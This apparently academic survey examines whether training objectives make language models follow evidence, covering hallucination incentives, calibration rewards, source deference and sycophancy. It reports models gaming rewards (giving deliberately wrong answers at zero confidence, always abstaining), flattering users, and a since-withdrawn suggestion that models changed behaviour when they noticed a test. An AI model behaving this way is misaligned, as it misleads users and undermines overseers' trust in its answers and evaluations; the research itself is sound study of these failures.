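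Nejati-Mehr and colleagues define honesty more broadly than saying what one believes. In their view, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives them good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in whatever the two are doing together. In conversation, honesty in this sense rules out saying things without adequate evidence, so an honest character must respect at least one evidence norm. It also rules out claims that the listener would not rely on if they knew how strong the evidence was. If a forecaster is 60% confident that it will stay dry, "It should stay dry" may be honest enough for someone planning a walk after dinner, but someone choosing a climbing route needs to know that the forecaster sees a 40% chance of rain.

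This broader definition also answers a worry that Owain Evans and colleagues raised in 2021. If a system only has to say what it believes, it has an incentive to believe whatever would be useful to say. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues compare this to a detective who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector. He takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, then sincerely tells the members that it is, as part of his plan to deceive them. A character who was honest in the broader sense would not take the pill, so it would have a reason not to manipulate its own beliefs.

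Honesty requires different things of speakers in different social roles, and nobody has clearly defined a chatbot's role. A professor leading a seminar can state and examine a disturbing argument that a friend should not put to someone in distress. A chatbot may be talking to either kind of listener. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues therefore think developers will find it hard to train for honesty in a way that makes a system safe. They also argue that a system can be honest only if it makes sense to treat it as a person. They would call Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI reliable, as a calculator is, but not honest.

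Companies already write down ethical principles for their models, and Loi argues that they should add an "epistemic constitution", a set of norms for forming and expressing beliefs that anyone can inspect and challenge. Part of the motivation is that one model justified its ratings of arguments by opposite principles in different conversations. In one, the principle was that an argument's source is irrelevant, and in another, that the source is important.

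Loi contrasts two kinds of constitution. Under a "Platonic" one, a model would by default judge arguments on their logic and evidence and ignore who made them. Under a "Liberal" one, which Loi prefers, it would follow fair procedures that protect collective inquiry, and could consider the source as long as it treated all sides alike. Loi accepts that the Platonic approach suits claims people can check directly, but argues that most of what AI systems encounter is testimony.

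Someone who cared only about truth could support either constitution, yet a model would treat the same testimony differently under each. A goal of truth therefore leaves important questions about evidence open, to be answered either by written norms or by whatever training produces.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), a group mostly from Google DeepMind, also treat good handling of evidence as something to design and check. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* defines an epistemic AI agent as one that pursues goals such as gaining knowledge and avoiding error without sustained human input, and that actively shapes what others know. The paper leaves open whether such an agent has justified beliefs. The group argues that people should trust an agent only if it is demonstrably competent, others can test its claims, and it behaves in epistemically virtuous ways. Every agent that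 fits their definition already has epistemic goals, so they evidently do not think those goals are enough to produce the virtues.

Character training is also vulnerable to goal misgeneralisation, since a model could learn to sound like a careful forecaster without learning to weigh evidence like one. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system's commitment to a norm consists in its capacity to keep performing efficiently by changing itself in appropriate ways. This suggests testing what the weather model does when its thermometer jams. A model committed to following the evidence should look for another way to estimate the temperature, while one that has only learned to sound like a forecaster may carry on as before.

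Researchers could also change the character and keep the evidence the same. If a model follows the evidence only because its character does, then asking it to play a boastful forecaster who is never in doubt should change how it treats the warm reading. If the guarantee holds, its confidence should stay at 0.6 whatever role it plays. The model's answer alone would not show which prediction is right, because a model can say things in character that it doesn't believe. Researchers would need some other sign of its confidence, such as whether it still advises the user to take an umbrella.

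### Whether language models have beliefs

Even a model that perfectly imitates a careful forecaster may not believe anything. In *The Unruly Mind*, Schnurr (2017) examines and opposes doxastic normativism, the theory that being subject to a norm is part of what makes a state a belief. Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, argues that if any theory of this kind is true, even one on which the norm is trivial or purely conceptual, the structure of language models makes them incapable of belief. On this argument, they could have beliefs only if belief has no norms at all. Hofweber and colleagues also make truth the standard of belief, but they think training can make that standard apply to a model's states, so the disagreement is partly about what training can do.

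If Hernandez Flowerman is right, Shah's dilemma for Velleman becomes more serious for the guarantee. If being moved by truth is part of what belief is, a system that is not moved by truth is not a believer at all, so the argument implies nothing about its behaviour. Such a system will still answer questions and write code, and people will still act on what it produces. A less demanding account of belief would again weaken the conclusion.

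The same problem can arise one subject at a time. If truth regulates the weather model's states about temperature but not those about sunshine, the model has beliefs only about temperature. Anyone who claims that it has beliefs about sunshine too would have to show this separately, most obviously by checking whether its answers about sunshine respond to evidence.

Several philosophers reply that language models may well have beliefs. Doubters often point out that developers train models only to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that representing the world may be a good way to predict text, just as knowing some physics helps predict the next word of a physics textbook. They cite an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. A separate classifier could identify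 each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model played equally well in games that started with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training.

This is good evidence that a model can represent things nobody trained it to represent. It is weaker evidence of belief, and other researchers have suggested that the model selected its moves using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, because on most theories beliefs work with desires to guide action, and they do not think anyone has yet shown that a language model's representations do this reliably enough.

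Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, respond to the charge that a model is "just predicting the next token". They argue that neuroscience can explain human behaviour too, and this doesn't obviously show that people have no beliefs. They also argue that predicting the next word can require reasoning. For example, if a text says that all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, the model has to complete the conclusion.

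They also warn against reading too much into isolated failures. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on his son, saying "that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some language models gave this answer even when the prompt stressed that the surgeon was a man. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, without noticing that it was Noah's ark. This is a fair defence of the idea that models have beliefs, but it depends on allowing believers to overlook evidence they have just been given, which the guarantee is supposed to rule out.

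Drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models may have a lean kind of belief. A lean belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and plays the causal role people ordinarily expect of beliefs. People ordinarily expect beliefs to change with the evidence, so a model with lean beliefs should often follow the evidence. But people also expect some beliefs to be stubborn or wishful, and a lean belief could be either. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose more specific conditions for a state to count as belief-like.

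Grace Helton ties belief more tightly to evidence, arguing that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong counterevidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, which may seem to rule out beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models can learn from what is in the prompt, and often answer better after seeing a few worked examples. The temporary states that arise as a model processes a prompt could therefore pass Helton's test, even though the information stored in its weights might fail. On Helton's view, then, any model with beliefs can follow strong evidence. But the guarantee also needs a motive to follow it, since a model that can revise its view about sunshine may still not do so.

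Interpretationism has the least demanding requirements for belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explain that on this view a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well, so even very simple creatures could qualify. The philosopher David Chalmers sets aside the dispute about whether that is enough for real belief by using the term "quasi-belief" for what a system has when its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer. Researchers can then study what a model quasi-believes without settling whether it has a mind.

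The guarantee does not hold for quasi-beliefs. We attribute the quasi-belief to the weather model partly because of how it responds to the warm reading, so the quasi-belief cannot guarantee that the model will respond in the same way to the next question.

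## Whether truth objectives reward following the evidence

The guarantee fails at its first link if training for true answers does not reward following the evidence. This link is easier to check than the others because we can work out which response scores highest under a given objective without knowing the model's goals or beliefs.

### Predicting text

In pre-training, developers adjust a model to minimise the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best expected score by giving each continuation its real probability given the text so far. If 60% of station reports that include a warm reading go on to mention sunshine, the model does best to predict sunshine with probability 0.6 after a warm reading, adjusting that figure when other clues improve the prediction.

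Pre-training therefore rewards something very close to conditionalization, but for predictions about text. If reporters like to mention sunshine and do so in 80% of these reports, the best prediction is 0.8, even if the sun shone on only 60% of the days. An early mathematical account of hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala has the same gap between text and truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a "fact" in that account is any statement that could appear in the training text. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, so repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes does not count.

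Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that learning to predict text leads to falsehoods even if the training text contains none. Suppose the text usually gives people's birthdays but leaves out one person's. The model has learned that a date comes next but has no evidence about which one, so its best prediction spreads probability over every date in the year. When it generates text, it picks one date and is almost certainly wrong. The reader sees only a confident date, even though the model's probabilities fit its evidence.

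To prove this, Kalai and colleagues compared writing statements with sorting them into valid ones and errors. They showed that a well-calibrated model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. They also estimated how many errors to expect on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of things seen once to judge how much remains unseen. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text mentions them many times.

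A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors but predict text very badly. Developers therefore have to train a model away from the best text predictions to stop it from inventing birthdays.

### Pleasing raters

Preference ratings reward following the evidence only to the extent that raters check whether the model did so. Kalai and colleagues report that training on ratings has reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions, presumably because raters can spot them. But a rater who reads "it was sunny" cannot tell whether the model had good grounds for saying so. Even a rater with the thermometer reading would have to do the calculation to see that the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 rather than 0.95.

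Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, measured how preference training changed confidence in four families of small open models. Moon defined overconfidence on multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gives its chosen option minus the share of questions it gets right. Overconfidence rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy hardly changed. Preference training seems to have inflated confidence without destroying the information behind it, since confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and a single adjustment to each model's probabilities removed nearly all the difference in calibration.

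The four families have similar training recipes, and Moon did not compare them with copies trained differently at the same stage. Preferences can also come from AI judges, so this is only indirect evidence about human raters.

### Marking answers right or wrong

Developers often give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this rewards guessing. If a weather model is 60% confident that it will be sunny, "sunny" earns 0.6 points on average, "not sunny" earns 0.4 and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing never scores worse than "I don't know", however weak the evidence is. A model with no evidence about whether the number of ducks in the world is odd or even still earns half a point on average by guessing. Feldman and Conee consider suspending judgement the fitting attitude in such a case, but it earns nothing under this scoring.

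This marking scheme rewards picking the answer that the evidence favours, which is one part of following the evidence. But "sunny" earns the same mark whether the model's confidence is 0.51 or 0.99, so the scheme doesn't reward the model for using evidence that changes the probability of sunshine without changing which answer is more likely.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, but scored slightly lower on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

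*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no such credit in four other well-known benchmarks. It also notes that even a blind guess has a decent chance of earning a point on a multiple-choice question, while guessing on an open question is likely to help only if the model has some idea of the answer.

Benchmarks influence training even though they are not training objectives, because developers choose data and algorithms partly by their effect on benchmark scores. Some also train models on benchmark questions, using the benchmark's marking scheme as the reward. *KARL* (2026) reports that this kind of reward made models more accurate but stopped them from ever abstaining.

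### Making wrong answers costly

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A claim with p = 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. A claim with p = 0.8 scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Here are the expected scores for answering under four penalties.

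| Confidence | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A penalty for wrong answers rewards suspending judgement when the evidence is too weak. How much evidence is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the evidence does not determine. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that the same model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when a mistake would be serious.

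On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated confidence threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, each would have scored higher by never answering.

They also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer aiming for accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

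*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the whole explanation. It argues that a language model can only generate text, so it can only guess, and that incentives change the style of its output but leave hallucination unavoidable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues instead that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Rewards clearly do change how often models answer. According to *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. But the objection still raises the question of whether a model that writes "I don't know" does so because its evidence is weak.

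Moon's experiments suggest that models, at least small ones, often do not adjust to a stated threshold. He gave twelve versions of the four open models factual questions, with a threshold of 0.75 stated in the prompt. Adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention therefore depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the stakes.

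Abstention was already so common that it had little room to rise, but it did not rise without the extra line either. In that condition, Moon found that models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which no fixed confidence in an answer could justify. For one version, this happened on 40% of the questions.

To test whether the models just didn't know how confident to be, Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked them to either give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.037. Two larger models did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but barely adjusted how often they abstained when they had to judge for themselves whether their answers were correct.

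These experiments tested whether models obey a rule in the prompt, and most of the models had never been rewarded for obeying one. Training on the rule could work better. A reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. But *KARL* reports that models trained this way often learned to abstain on every question. Early in training, when a model gets most hard questions wrong, abstaining is the better choice. However, a model that never attempts a question gets no reward for learning to answer it. So an objective can reward a model for responding sensibly to the evidence it has, yet discourage it from getting better at finding the answer.

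### Rewarding stated confidence

A penalty with one threshold still ignores much of the evidence. With t = 0.75, a model has the same best response at 0.76 as at 0.99. Developers can avoid this by asking for a degree of confidence and scoring it with a proper scoring rule. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show how closely the two approaches are related. Suppose a model states a confidence c, and we mark it as if it had faced every possible threshold, answering wherever t was below c and abstaining elsewhere. If we give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t) and add up the scores, a right answer earns

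1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one earns −c². This is the ordinary right-or-wrong mark minus the Brier penalty.

The ordinary mark for a correct answer is essential. The earlier Brier calculation treated the claim as fixed, but a model in training also chooses which answer to give. If only the Brier penalty counts, the model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state a confidence of 0 and earn a perfect score. Its answers would be useless even though its confidence fit the evidence perfectly. Tan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, with this reward and with a logarithmic version of it, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

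With a point for being right, a model that has probability p of a correct answer and honestly states it can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, so the model gains by finding the best answer it can. Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On hard questions, the model then does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Tan and colleagues trained the model with the doubled penalty on questions with some of the source material removed. Its accuracy on the hardest questions was 10%, compared with 21% when the reward was for correctness alone. On the easiest questions the drop was proportionally smaller, from 63% to 53%.

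The five objectives have different best responses when the weather model receives more evidence and its confidence in sunshine rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Objective | Best response at 0.6 | Best response at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Match how often similar texts mention sunshine | Match how often texts with the new evidence mention it |
| Preference ratings | Whatever raters prefer | Whatever raters prefer |
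| Right or wrong | "Sunny" | "Sunny" |
| Right or wrong, with a penalty of 3 | "I don't know" | "Sunny" |
| Right or wrong, minus the Brier penalty | "Sunny", with confidence 0.6 | "Sunny", with confidence 0.8 |

The last objective comes closest to rewarding models for following the Bayesian norm, because every change in the probability of sunshine changes the best response. It also increases the reward for using weak evidence. Under the Brier penalty alone, using the thermometer improved the weather model's expected score by only 0.01. When the model also earns a point for correctly choosing "sunny" or "not sunny", using the thermometer raises its expected reward from 0.5² = 0.25 to 0.6² = 0.36.

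Still, the reward depends only on the answer, the stated confidence and the truth, so Ham would get the same reward for confidence caused by a hammer blow as Tia would for hers. Training favours using evidence wherever doing so improves the score. This is the conditional incentive that instrumentalists describe, and it is weaker than a reward for following the evidence as such.

### Rewarding agreement with self-assessment

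Developers could instead reward good reasoning directly. Many AI agents already check their own work, so one natural objective would reward an agent when its conclusions agree with its judgement of whether they are justified. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) argues that training can satisfy this objective by making the agent worse.

Epistemic akrasia means believing something while also believing that one's evidence does not justify it. In Agolli's main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly infers that attackers could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually contain mistakes. The warning is misleading in this case, but the part of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts it. The agent still believes the function is unsafe.

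The agent may be keeping its conclusion partly because of information that its self-assessment can't access, so it isn't obvious that it should drop the conclusion. Agolli supposes that an agent receives warnings about 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 came from sound reasoning and 900 from defective reasoning. Keeping a sound conclusion earns 1 point, keeping a defective one loses 1, and dropping either earns nothing. An agent that drops them all scores 0, and one that keeps them all scores 100 − 900 = −800.

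Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present for 95% of the sound conclusions and 5% of the defective ones. If it keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it keeps 95 sound ones and 45 defective ones, and scores 50. Its self-assessment cannot use this signal and relies on a separate, fallible check. The self-assessment approves 39 of the 140 kept conclusions and rejects the other 101.

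| Conclusions the agent keeps | Sound | Defective | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |
| Self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 | 13 |
| All | 95 | 45 | 50 |

If the self-assessment has a veto, the agent loses the 101 rejected conclusions and its score falls from 50 to 37, even though the self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. The score falls because the veto changes the outcome only when the self-assessment rejects a conclusion the agent would have kept, and in most of those cases the signal has detected something that the check missed.

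The opposite remedy, which Agolli calls an echo, is to make the self-assessment approve whatever the agent keeps, and this can be just as harmful. In his example, an auditing agent sees two ledger entries with the same identifier and concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion. An echo would remove the only part of the agent that had noticed the mistake. A reward for agreement is the same whether training produces a veto or an echo, so it cannot distinguish an agent that has improved from one that has got worse.

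Under Agolli's alternative, Comparative Authority, an agent should scrutinize a conclusion after a negative self-assessment, but should not automatically have to withdraw it. The self-assessment should override the conclusion only if there is evidence that such overrides help the agent separate sound from defective reasoning among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Reliable information behind those conclusions should also be able to correct the self-assessment, as long as the self-assessment keeps some independent checks.

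In the example, the conclusions that the self-assessment rejects are much more likely to be wrong than those it approves, so its disagreement with the agent helps identify which conclusions are worth checking before the agent reports them. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, and that each check deducts 0.2 points and always identifies defective reasoning. Reporting the 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8.

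Agolli invented these numbers, and he acknowledges that nobody has shown current models to have such a signal. Researchers have found internal signs of whether a model's answer is correct, but a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. But his argument against rewarding agreement doesn't depend on the signal, because any agent could earn that reward by repeating what it is meant to agree with.

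Comparative Authority requires someone to establish which reasoning was sound. If people do this by judging the agent's reasoning, a model could learn to predict their verdicts, as the code-checking model learned to predict the engineer's. Developers could reduce this risk by using artificial problems whose correct solution they can calculate. They could generate thousands of imaginary weather stations with known probabilities and reward a model for raising its probability estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 when Bayes' rule requires it. This would directly reward following the evidence norm, but only on artificial problems.

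### Comparing objectives on the same evidence

These calculations show which response each objective rewards most, but training may not produce that response. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to train copies of one model under different objectives and test them on the same evidence.

Tan and colleagues trained copies of the same small models on the same questions with different rewards. Copies rewarded only for correctness were generally the most overconfident, while including a suitable score for confidence in the reward generally improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But they measured calibration, and a model can be well calibrated while neglecting the evidence on each question. One of their datasets, which has two sources removed at random from each question, could support a better test. Researchers could ask the same question with and without the crucial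 source and measure how much each copy's confidence changes.

Researchers could make an even more exact comparison with the weather station by showing each copy a warm reading, a cold reading, or a warm reading from a jammed thermometer, and checking its confidence in sunshine against the 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 that Bayes' rule gives. If the copy trained only for correct answers adjusted its confidence as well as the copy trained with the Brier penalty, the choice of objective would matter little for this skill, which might come from pre-training. If only the Brier-trained copy adjusted properly, the objective would matter a great deal.

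The researchers would need a measure of confidence that is fair to both copies, because only one would have practiced stating a number. They could offer each copy a series of bets on sunshine at different odds, though Moon's results suggest first checking that it interprets the payoffs correctly.

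## How models weigh evidence, and what happens when other goals compete

A model that becomes 95% confident of sunshine after one warm reading may be bad at weighing evidence, or it may weigh evidence well but have another aim, such as agreeing with a user who hopes it was sunny. Poor weighing would break the guarantee's fourth link, which concerns ability. A competing aim would suggest that the model lacks truth as its goal or that this goal doesn't influence its answers enough. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by keeping the evidence fixed and changing what the model stands to gain, or by showing the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model that has nothing at stake.

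### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant evidence

Evidence for a claim should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower that confidence, and irrelevant material should not change it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, behave this way. The researchers asked the models questions about science, trivia and school maths, supplied different kinds of material alongside them, and had the models state their confidence in their answers. The averages below are for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

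| Material supplied | Confidence, science | Correct, science | Confidence, maths | Correct, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 67% | 0.74 | 8% |
| A correct explanation | 0.94 | 84% | 1.00 | 95% |
| About half of that explanation | 0.93 | 77% | 0.96 | 67% |
| An explanation for a different question | 0.71 | 53% | 0.77 | 7% |
| An explanation with every sentence contradicted | 0.83 | 57% | 0.93 | 2% |

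The model made good use of correct explanations. But on science questions, an explanation written for a different question lowered both its confidence and its accuracy, when it should have had no effect. GPT-4o was less affected by irrelevant material. On trivia, its accuracy fell only from 94% to 93.5%, although its confidence fell from about 0.92 to 0.88.

The most alarming figures come from maths, where false explanations made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more confident and almost always wrong. This may not be a failure to follow the evidence, because each model stated its confidence in whatever answer it gave, and its answer may have changed after it saw the explanation. A model that relies on a worked solution should be more confident in that solution's answer than in its own unaided guess, even if the solution is wrong. A fairer test would measure the model's confidence in one fixed answer, with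 and without the explanation.

Kim and colleagues also supplied maths solutions with faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence rose to 0.99, so it either missed the faulty steps or ignored them. But both models appropriately stated more confidence when the same answer came from a reputable source than when it came from an anonymous post.

No one in these experiments stated an opinion for the model to agree with, so its lower accuracy on science looks like an inability to ignore irrelevant material. The model may instead have treated the passage as relevant because people who supply a passage with a question usually mean it to help. Researchers could test this by telling the model that they picked the passage at random. If its accuracy still fell, the model would be unable to ignore irrelevant material.

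### Drift towards a first opinion

A Bayesian's confidence should not drift in a direction predictable from its starting value. When the weather model takes a reading, its confidence in sunshine is as likely to rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as to fall to 0.4, so on average it stays at 0.5. If a rise could be predicted, the model's confidence should already have been higher. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

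In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) turned the property into a test. Across many questions, they fitted a straight line relating a model's confidence before a step of reasoning to the change in confidence that followed. The slope of the line is the Martingale Score, which should be zero. With a score of 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 confidence gains on average 0.05 more than one that starts at 0.3, so reasoning tends to reinforce the model's first opinion.

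They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, on forecasts, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, no combination showed a statistically significant drift.

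Another AI model read the transcripts and estimated how confident each model was. Random errors in these estimates cannot explain the positive scores, because overestimating a model's starting confidence makes the later change look too small, which pushes the score below zero. A better alternative explanation is that the models were underconfident at the start. If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to claims that are true 80% of the time, good reasoning should raise its confidence further. But in forecasting, higher scores went with worse predictions, which suggests that much of the drift was a mistake.

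Instructions to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072, so the drift doesn't look like a simple lack of motivation. It also isn't clearly an inability to weigh evidence, because the models were mostly working with material they already had. He et al. left responses to new outside evidence for later work. To test whether the first opinion causes the drift, researchers could give two copies of a model the same question and notes but opposite first opinions. If each copy ended up closer to its own starting point than the notes could justify, the opinion itself would be causing the drift.

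### Who makes the claim, and how it arrives

Weighing evidence also involves judging how much a source's identity should count. In experiments supporting Loi's case for an epistemic constitution, an AI model prompted Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o to rate the strength of a policy argument, first without a named source and then with the argument attributed to German politicians and institutions. Claude Sonnet 4 rated one argument about the dangers of adversarial AI at 0.65 without a named source, 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hacker association. GPT-4o's ratings of the same argument varied much less, from 0.70 to 0.82.

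A source's expertise may be a reason to believe a claim that nobody can check, but it is hard to see how it makes an argument stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 also treated sources inconsistently when they argued against their usual views. It gave 0.65 to an unattributed argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, but 0.58 to the same argument when it was attributed to a left-leaning foundation, and its explanation was that the position didn't fit the foundation's usual views. Its rating of an argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for fiscal conservatism.

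The ratings usually came one after another in a single conversation, so earlier answers could have influenced later ones. Loi's preregistered follow-up study collected 2,976 usable ratings, mostly from five chat systems. It found that a name's effect depends on the argument it accompanies, and it supports the idea that the effect in the prominent cases depends on whether the position fits the source.

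In some conversations, the names made no difference. In January 2026, Loi concluded that the models had noticed the test and started ignoring sources. That would have been good evidence about motivation, because a model that drops a habit when someone is checking could have dropped it all along. But Loi withdrew this explanation in an October 2026 revision. Eight of the 26 conversations produced identical ratings throughout, and the records don't show why. The wording that supposedly revealed the test also appeared in conversations where the ratings varied widely. Researchers could settle the question by making the same requests in separate conversations, with and without a sentence that reveals the test.

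A claim's form can matter as much as its source. In a small pilot, *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), AI agents first committed to a reading of a medical image and then received a false finding. The strongest of four model tiers deferred to it 8% of the time when it came from a software tool, but 77% when it came as prose attributed to a source. The weakest tier deferred more than 80% of the time either way.

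The strongest models could evidently reject the false finding, since they usually did so when a tool supplied it. They may have given the prose more weight because it seemed to come from an expert, because it resembled a user's opinion, or because they treated the tool as unreliable. The pilot can't distinguish these explanations because it changed the attribution and the form together. Adding two conditions, a tool that reports an expert's opinion and an expert who reports a tool's output, would separate them.

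### Sycophancy and rational updating

Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want, without new evidence. It is hard to measure because a user's opinion may itself be evidence. If someone who lives near the weather station says it was sunny, the weather model should probably become more confident that it was.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, separate sycophancy from a model's response to the opinion itself. They ask for the model's probability when nobody gives an opinion, when an unnamed person gives one, and when the user gives the same one. Suppose that after a warm reading, the weather model's confidence in sunshine is 0.60 without any opinion, 0.65 if "someone" thinks it was sunny, and 0.75 if the user thinks so. The method treats the first 0.05 increase as a response to the opinion and the remaining 0.10 as sycophancy.

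Atwell and colleagues applied the method to predictions about how conversations would end, judgements about morality, and judgements about what different cultures find acceptable. Models shifted further towards the user's opinion than towards a third party's. The researchers also had each model state its starting confidence and how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true or false, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what its final confidence should have been. For models that already overreacted to evidence, sycophancy usually added to the error. For models that underreacted, it could reduce the error by accident. If the weather model barely used the warm reading and stopped at 0.52, a user's enthusiasm might push it to the correct figure of 0.60, even though that enthusiasm isn't evidence about the weather.

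The comparison assumes that a user knows no more than a stranger. This is often false, since a user who describes their own town or symptoms knows more about them than an unnamed third party. The extra shift is therefore clear evidence of sycophancy only where the user has no special knowledge.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested newer models from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party, an expert, a reference work, several sources that agreed, or a lookup tool.

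Models followed all of these sources some of the time, and apparently credible ones far more often than the user. They were also more likely to follow a source with a better stated record of accuracy. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually switched to the source's. All of this is consistent with the evidence norms. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

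Shapira and colleagues tested whether that pull comes from a wish to please by varying who the model was told would see its answer. In one condition, the user would see it and might respond. In the other, only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same influence either way. This counts against the idea that models know the right answer and hide it to keep the user happy. Training could still be responsible, because rewards for agreeable answers could have taught models to give users' claims too much weight in every setting, even when they have no wish to please.

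Models that resisted users also tended to resist stronger evidence. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and a trustworthy source's answer 98% of the time. The figures for Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 does much better on the usual measures of sycophancy, but it may be more stubborn without being more discriminating, since its two figures differ by only six points. Instructions that warned a model against deferring to users also made it defer less to reliable sources.

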